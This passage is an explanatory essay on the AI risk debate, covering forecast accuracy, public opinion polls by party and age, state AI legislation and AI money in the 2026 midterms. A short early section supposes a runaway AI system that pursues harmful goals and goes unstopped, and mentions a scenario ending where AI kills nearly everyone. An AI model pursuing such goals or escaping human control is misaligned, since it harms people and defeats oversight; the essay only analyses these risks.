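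Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened more systematically. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given 2054 as their median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

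Other reviews found the forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for a test of computer hacking was far too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 had been about right by the time ChatGPT appeared. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. Forecasters seem to have underestimated progress mainly when it sped up, and those who dismissed recent capabilities as hype have been the least accurate.

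This matters less to the debate over catastrophe than it might appear. A catastrophe from runaway AI requires at least that people build a sufficiently capable system, that it pursues harmful goals, and that nobody stops it. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. An invented sceptic who gives them 30%, 4% and 10% would reach 0.12%, the same as the sceptical group's final median. If the sceptic became certain that capable AI was coming, the product would rise to only 0.4%. The same change would move an invented pessimist who gives the steps 80%, 50% and 50% from 20% to 25%. After both had corrected for underestimating the pace of progress, their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 60.

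Speed could affect the later steps too. If AI advances faster than expected, engineers have less time to build and test guardrails, which weakens LeCun's argument from gradual development. Speed matters less to the question of whether good AI systems could defeat a rogue one.

Events have so far moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control. Both follow the same story up to 2027, so the scenario's accuracy about pace so far doesn't show which ending is more likely.

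### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The charge of distraction is easier to test, at least in part. In 2025, University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, based on three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then rated their concern about different risks.

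The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, so concern about one risk apparently did not reduce concern about another. Participants were far more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, because the experiment randomly assigned headlines to a large sample. But the critics whom Bristow and colleagues describe worry mostly about regulators, researchers and funders, whose time and money are limited. A minister with one bill to write may have to choose between rules on hiring software and rules on superintelligence, even if voters care about both. The experiment also cannot show what years of coverage would do, because people read only a few headlines in one sitting. Testing the rest of the charge would require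 tracking budgets and legislation.

### Signatures from every side

The camps sometimes overlap in public. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it. In November 2026 the same organisation gathered signatures against Amodei's company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* charges Anthropic with warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and with using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. The statement appeared the day before the company's shares began trading and had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

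The signers are an unusual mix. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they "disagree on almost everything". Yampolskiy signed, as did Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long thought such fears overblown, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name "Beff Jezos". Émile Torres, a philosopher who treats concern about existential risk as part of a harmful ideology, signed alongside several people Torres criticises.

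The statement's wording helps explain how they could all sign it. It presents the danger of self-improving AI as Anthropic's own warning, so a signer who thinks the warning is nonsense can still accuse the company of hypocrisy. Much of the rest is about power, and accelerationists who want AI to be open to everyone dislike a dominant company as much as Torres does. The list of signers is therefore poor evidence that they have come closer to agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

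The signers' agreement is better evidence that opinions about AI have not yet settled into two opposing sets of views. Bristow and colleagues cite research finding that conflicts become more destructive when the same people oppose each other on every issue, and less so when opponents on one issue are allies on another. But a common target can unite almost anyone briefly, and these signers have not yet agreed on a law they would all support.

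## What the public thinks of AI risk, by party

Many American voters in both parties are uneasy about AI, and the partisan gap is small on the broadest questions. But the party that worries more has changed since 2021, and by September 2026 the parties differed by more than 20 points on some questions.

### How the parties changed places

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had gone. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, put the shares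 at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of it.)

The Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, and then to 51%. The Republican share fell from about 59% in 2023 to about 50%. The gap closed mostly because Republicans became less worried.

This change is not visible in the national total. The share of adults mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Age groups also changed places while the total held steady. Between 2023 and 2026, the mainly concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

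Age explains little of the early Republican lead in worry. Republicans are older on average, and in 2021 older people were more worried (43% of those aged 65 and over, against 31% of those under 30). But if the share of people over 50 was 15 points higher among Republicans, and people over 50 were 10 points more likely to be worried, age would account for only 1.5 points of the gap.

Republicans' greater early concern fits poorly with the theory of cultural cognition. The theory holds that views of risk follow group values, so a new product of large corporations should have worried Democrats more from the start. A defender can reply that AI was not yet a sign of party loyalty. That is reasonable, but nobody could have used it in 2021 to predict how opinion would change.

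Before ChatGPT appeared, Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology were all important influences on attitudes. These values overlap only partly with party, so they can shape opinion without producing the partisan gap one would expect.

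### Confidence in the people in charge

Opinion about who can be trusted with AI also reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares the shares with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
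|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

Distrust of the government was 16 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in the first survey, but 13 points higher among Democrats in the second. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people usually trust the government more when their own party runs it. Much of this reversal may therefore have little to do with AI.

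Americans' views on regulating AI also depend partly on who the regulator is. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

The change in views of companies, where the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12, is harder to explain this way because the same companies were building AI under both presidents. Democrats may have come to associate the companies with the new administration, or changes in AI itself may have affected the parties differently. Two surveys two years apart can't separate those explanations.

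### The Annenberg surveys of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same questions twice in 2026, and most of the same people answered both times. The first wave ran from February to March and the second from June to July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of results:

| Question | Wave | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
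|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Feb–Mar | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| | Jun–Jul | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| | Jun–Jul | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Feb–Mar | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| | Jun–Jul | 69% | 54% | 15 |

Before reading anything into a gap, it is worth checking whether chance could have produced it. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

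1.96 × √(d × [p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2])

where p1 and p2 are the two shares and n1 and n2 are the numbers of people in each group. The design effect, d, allows for the weighting that makes a sample resemble the population, which costs some precision. In the second wave d was 1.67 for the whole sample, and 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans took part. If the same design effect holds within each party, the margin is about 7 points for both of the first two questions. The 22-point gap on regulation is far outside it. The 5-point gap on AI's overall effect is inside it, so this survey alone does not show that Democrats are more pessimistic.

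The difference between the parties is probably real, though. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A 6-point gap is much less likely to be due to chance in a sample that large.

Between the two Annenberg waves, the share of all adults who expected a negative effect fell by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval −7.2 to 2.4), and the share who thought government had done too little rose by 2.5 points (−2.1 to 7.2). Neither change exceeds sampling error, nor do the small changes in the partisan gaps. However, many individuals changed their answers. The correlation between people's expectations of AI in the two waves was 0.64, which suggests that many of them hold their views loosely.

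Only opposition to local data centres clearly changed. It rose by 11.8 points, from 49% to 61% (confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). The increase was 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which hardly changed the gap between them and suggests that concern can rise quickly in both parties at once.

(The figures for independents don't match across Annenberg's publications. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a press release on the first wave, 72% of independents said government had done too little. The later tables, which put people who gave no party in the same group, have 61% for the same wave.)

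Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation of it. In the first wave, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect said government had done too little, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive one. This fits O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that seeing benefits in AI affected whether people wanted it used but not how they wanted it governed.

The surveys also covered 13 specific areas of life. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in all 13, by an average of 11 points, about twice the gap on AI's overall effect. The widest gap was over the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. The figures for jobs were 66% and 50%. The parties differed little on medical research, where 57% of each expected AI to help.

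The pattern suggests that party differences over AI reflect existing disagreements. Americans were already divided over the environment, so they can answer a question about AI and the environment partly from views they already held. A question about AI's overall effect is less tied to an existing disagreement, and about a third of each party said the good and bad effects would be equal.

### Why the polls seem to conflict

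In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" after finding that 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents thought it at least somewhat risky. Eleven months later, the parties were sharply divided in an online YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans.

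The choice of cut-off doesn't seem to be enough to explain the different results, even though "at least somewhat risky" is a much lower bar than "very serious". When Eom and colleagues counted only the two highest answers on their five-point scale, the shares were 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans. That is the fairest comparison with YouGov's question, because about half of all respondents chose one of those two answers, while only a fifth chose the highest. There could still be a larger gap in the highest answer alone, but only if the second-highest answer had a gap in the opposite direction.

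Wording may account for some of the rest. The Wisconsin respondents first read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations, as well as military and police uses. This may have made people in both parties think of everyday products. The phrase "AI risks", with no description, may have brought to mind whatever was in the news.

And the news had changed. By September 2026, AI researchers were warning publicly of extinction and company leaders were calling for a slowdown, which President Trump opposed. Placing the main questions in order of date makes a change over time look plausible:

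| Date | Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew (Anderson and Bishop) | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Oct 2025 | Wisconsin (Eom and colleagues) | Two highest levels of risk | 49% | 47% |
| Feb 2026 | Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | Bad for society | 43% | 37% |
| Jun–Jul 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Bad for the US | 41% | 36% |
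| Sept 2026 | YouGov | Risks very serious | 53% | 29% |

The poll questions in the table all differ, though, so the results don't prove that the parties moved apart in the summer of 2026. If Pew or Annenberg repeated their questions and still found a gap of 5 or 6 points, differences in wording would be the better explanation for the apparent change.

Polls also differ on how worried Americans are overall, usually because some offer a middle option. In October 2026, 57% told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In Pew's February survey, only 40% expected a bad effect and 16% a good one, while 31% said equally good and bad and 13% were unsure. If opinion was the same in both months and the two questions meant the same thing, the 44% who picked neither side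 in Pew's survey would have split 17 to 26 in favour of "good". People who hesitate over AI may be more favourable to it than people with a firm view, but a two-way question doesn't separate the two groups.

### Extinction and speed

A Politico poll in September 2026 found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

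These totals measure how concerned people are, not how likely they think extinction is. Americans were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac. That agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, in which participants cared more about present harms than about extinction.

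YouGov has the most useful evidence on division over extinction, because it asked about the risk in both 2023 and 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity hardly changed, from 45% to 44%, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%. The gap grew from 3 points to 17, and liberals became the more concerned group. These figures are by ideology rather than party, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans could be somewhat different.

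Pew's figures show Republicans becoming less worried after 2023, while YouGov's show no change among conservatives. Both can be right, because a person may get used to chatbots at work and become less anxious about AI in daily life without changing their mind about whether a far more powerful system could kill everyone.

The parties differ as much on the pace of AI development as they do on regulation. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Only 8% of all adults said it was developing too slowly. The partisan gap is large, but a majority of each party is on the same side, so a politician who promised to slow AI down would not be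 defying most voters in either party.

By the conversion in the first section, the 22-point gap on speed corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between party and opinion. The 5-point gap on AI's overall effect in the Annenberg survey corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Party is therefore a modest predictor of opinion on speed and a very weak predictor of general pessimism.

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports differences on other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Those priorities could lead the parties to disagree over a particular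 law even if both want humans to stay in control.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans would rather slow AI development than halt it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. Opposition to the most powerful systems is firmer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI shortly before the midterm elections in November.

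### Neither party owns the issue

Polls from September 2026 differ on which party voters prefer on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican lead, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called the party's only good news in that poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

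The AP-NORC results may explain why the answer is so unstable. In that survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, a difference well within sampling error. The most common answer, at 39%, was that neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Without that option, these people have to pick a party or say they don't know, and small differences in wording or sampling could decide which party leads.

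Some 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved, but this disapproval had not led to confidence in the Democrats. Annenberg also found that AI regulation divided the parties less than the other issues in its survey did. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

### Where age and use matter more than party

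On some questions, opinion differs more by age than by party. In the second Annenberg wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This 17-point gap is more than three times the gap between the parties. In Pew's February survey, 48% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest expected harm to society. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 were in the two highest risk categories, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over, while the parties were less than 2 points apart.

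The age gap also depends on the question. In June 2026, 59% of people aged 65 and over told Pew that AI made them more concerned than excited, slightly more than the 55% of those under 30. Older people seem uneasy about AI but less sure what it will do. In the February survey, 21% of them were unsure about its effect on society, compared with 8% of the youngest. Leaving out everyone who was unsure shrinks the age gap in expected harm from 13 points to about 8.

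Views differ even more by how much people use AI. In the second Annenberg wave, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. Using AI may reassure people, but it is just as possible that people who dislike AI avoid it. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was 25 points in the second wave, in the summer, but only 12 in the first, which included just 195 non-users.

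Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and the most likely to expect AI to harm society. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't always make people more comfortable with it.

Differences between men and women are about as large as those between the parties. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to be bad for society, and that 68% of women and 58% of men thought it was advancing too quickly. Asian Americans stood further apart than either. Only 24% of them expected a bad effect on society, compared with 43% of white Americans, and the difference remained after allowing for sex, age, income and education. (Pew interviewed Asian Americans only in English, so recent immigrants may be missing.)

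Party is a better guide than age or AI use to who wants the government to do more about AI, but a weaker guide to who expects harm from it. In the summer wave, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI differed by 22 points between parties, 8 points between non-users and heavy users, and 4 points between the youngest and oldest people.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychometric paradigm links fear of a hazard to two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, and AI seems to have plenty of both. Large majorities want to keep AI under human control, which suggests that people worry about losing control of it. In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

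People apparently worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. Among the Wisconsin respondents, 48.6% chose one of the two highest levels of risk for society, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves.

Unfamiliarity does not explain the rise in concern. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 48%, while the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%. In Pew's February survey, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 25% of the 127 people who had heard nothing at all, half of whom were unsure. The paradigm can partly explain this, because its "unknown" factor also covers risks that scientists themselves understand poorly. People can hear about AI every day and still believe, correctly, that experts do not know where it will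 lead.

Studies that ask people to rate AI on several scales tend to focus on risks and benefits. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 statements about possible future developments in AI. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96.4% of the variance in how much value people saw in each development, while perceived likelihood had no significant effect. Benefits had a larger effect than risks. The 96.4% figure is open to Sjöberg's objection to the psychometric studies, because it describes differences between the average ratings of the 71 developments, not differences between people.

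A high level of dread would explain why large majorities in both parties want human control, but not why liberals became much more afraid of extinction after 2023 while conservatives did not, since both were looking at the same technology. Party cues and group values are likelier explanations for that difference. Both predict that the parties will differ most among the best-informed people, so it would be useful for pollsters to publish concern broken down by party and knowledge together.

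### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Across the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 42% were equally concerned and excited, according to Tech Brew. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea. Differences between countries can be much larger than the gap between American parties.

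Researchers know far less about how left and right differ over AI in other countries. The American results are a poor guide because Democrats are both the party of the left and, since January 2025, the party out of power. British data could separate the two effects, since the main left-wing party, Labour, has been in government since July 2024. Labour voters should be more dissatisfied than Conservatives with the government's efforts on AI if left-wing values drive support for stricter rules, and less dissatisfied if distrust of the party in power matters more.

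## Parties, lawmakers and the press on AI risk

American politicians wrote their first AI laws without much of a party line. By late 2026 President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and Democrats were running advertisements against technology companies, but both parties were still divided internally.

### How a new issue acquires party lines

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI policy in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when votes often crossed party lines. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, but only 129 offices (about 2%) took part, from 44 states.

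The answers suggest wide agreement on general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that these risks would not be too hard to address.

But the sample is too small to show that the parties agreed. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on that 6-point gap is about 16 points, and the real gap could be anywhere from 22 points in the same direction to 10 in the opposite one. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it. The survey is more informative where the parties differed widely. For example, Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of the government building up its own expertise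 in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They describe four "partisan triggers" that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing field of policy the issue falls into.

### The four triggers

Whether lawmakers split along party lines over AI can depend on how the problem is defined. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents replied that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that bias in algorithms was only a theoretical problem. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then dropped the requirement and argued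 for transparency, because nobody outside the companies could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. This was a new problem, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. In Colorado two years later, the debate over AI in insurance pricing centred on racial discrimination, which the parties had argued about for decades, and legislators voted along party lines.

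In Illinois, agreement between the parties depended on the choice of policy tool. In 2019 the state passed a bill, with support from both parties, requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required some employers who relied on AI to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no means of enforcement and a Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water". In the survey, 67% of Democratic legislators preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on weak rules was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have seen the rules as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid stronger ones.

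Who testifies also matters. At the hearings on Colorado's insurance bill, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. When the state considered limits on facial recognition a year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour and only two witnesses opposed the bill. It won more Republican votes than the insurance bill. Businesses can also push Republicans towards regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho law. Its members stood to lose money if courts used software to release more defendants without bail.

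The fourth trigger is the existing policy field. In the survey, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. The figures for autonomous weapons were 65% and 29%. The parties hardly differed over self-driving vehicles (28% and 31%) or personalised recommendations (53% and 48%), which had no history of party conflict. Politicians and lobbyists can therefore look for a field where their proposal will meet less resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it was not purely a crime bill. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The testimony helped legislators see the bail bill as one about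 government use of AI.

These cases can't show how much each trigger matters on its own. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem, the witnesses and the field, and any of these differences could have won over the Republicans. The sample also includes only bills that became law, so it excludes any proposal that died in a party fight.

Still, the triggers suggest that politicians would find it easier to agree that existential risk from AI is real than to agree on a law to address it. Losing control of an AI system is a new problem that isn't tied to either party, as secret software was in Idaho. But most of the proposed remedies would give the government more power over private companies, which the parties have disagreed about for generations. Polls show a similar pattern among voters, who differ little by party on keeping AI under human control but a good deal on regulation.

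### Where the parties stood in late 2026

In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He also said "we can put guardrails" on AI but gave no details. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that he argued against comprehensive federal regulation, saying it would put American developers at a disadvantage to China.

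The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories were calling for slower development. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that they could slow down on their own without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. Some investors close to Trump thought the companies wanted rules that would lock in their lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the laboratories to meet and agree on an approach to safety.

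Other Republicans openly disagreed with the president. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the dangers seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

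Republicans also disagreed about data centres. Trump wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor", while Rogers wanted a one-year halt to new construction in Michigan. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter, reversed an earlier position and urged regulators to stop issuing new permits, as Leubsdorf (2026) notes in *Trump's adamant AI stance*.

Democrats mostly agreed that AI was urgent, and former President Obama was privately urging them to make it a top priority, but they had no common plan. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee with the power to demand documents and testimony. James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas, focused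 on job losses and exports of AI chips.

Republicans disagreed on whether the danger was serious, and Democrats disagreed on how to respond to it. These divisions should weaken party cues, because a Republican voter in September 2026 could hear Trump call the danger a hoax and Rogers call for a slowdown in the same news bulletin.

### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI regulation in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.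 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and that each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the Democratic candidate would have supported it whichever of them won.

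The networks then largely stayed out of close contests between the parties. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The most they spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

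Many Democrats attacked technology companies in their own advertising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which they did so, at an estimated cost of $60 million, and only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it may have overcounted. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some warned of the dangers of AI itself, but voters would have learned little from a typical one about what Democrats think of existential risk.

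The Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. This is hard to test because Republicans lost almost every close race. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those with money from the safety side. Jon Husted of Ohio, who had sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use, also lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but about two-thirds of that money came from the crypto industry.

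Ballot measures on data centres are better evidence about AI, since voters were not also choosing a party. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters chose to halt, restrict or ban data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. The measures took place in more than 30 localities across nine states. These results probably still overstate national opposition, because people organise ballot measures where a project has already angered their neighbours.

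### Beliefs about winners and losers

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues think voters are ready to divide over AI along party lines. For their *Public Opinion Quarterly* paper, *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and whom it would harm. The questions covered prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would make workers more useful or replace them.

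Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical technique that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). One expects AI to assist workers and bring lower prices and better products. Another, a significant part of the public, expects it to harm consumers and replace people's skills. People who see AI as a threat tend to prefer policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation, while optimists prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already line up with party preferences, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily use the divisions.

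The first part of that conclusion has more support than the second. A survey can show that pessimism about AI correlates with party preference, but it doesn't test what happens when a politician tries to exploit the connection. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests exploiting it may be difficult. They found that job losses from automation and AI did not win support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way losses from offshoring did.

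### What political messages about AI do

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages about automation and AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A random group of 3,304 read no message, and the rest read a statement by an invented politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none.

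Of those who read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign something. The statements changed those figures as follows:

| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The messages therefore changed what people wanted from the government but did not make them more willing to act. The pessimistic message, which was the closest to what Democrats said in 2026, had no clear effect on signing, so Battiston and colleagues' summary that politicisation reduces mobilisation is too broad.

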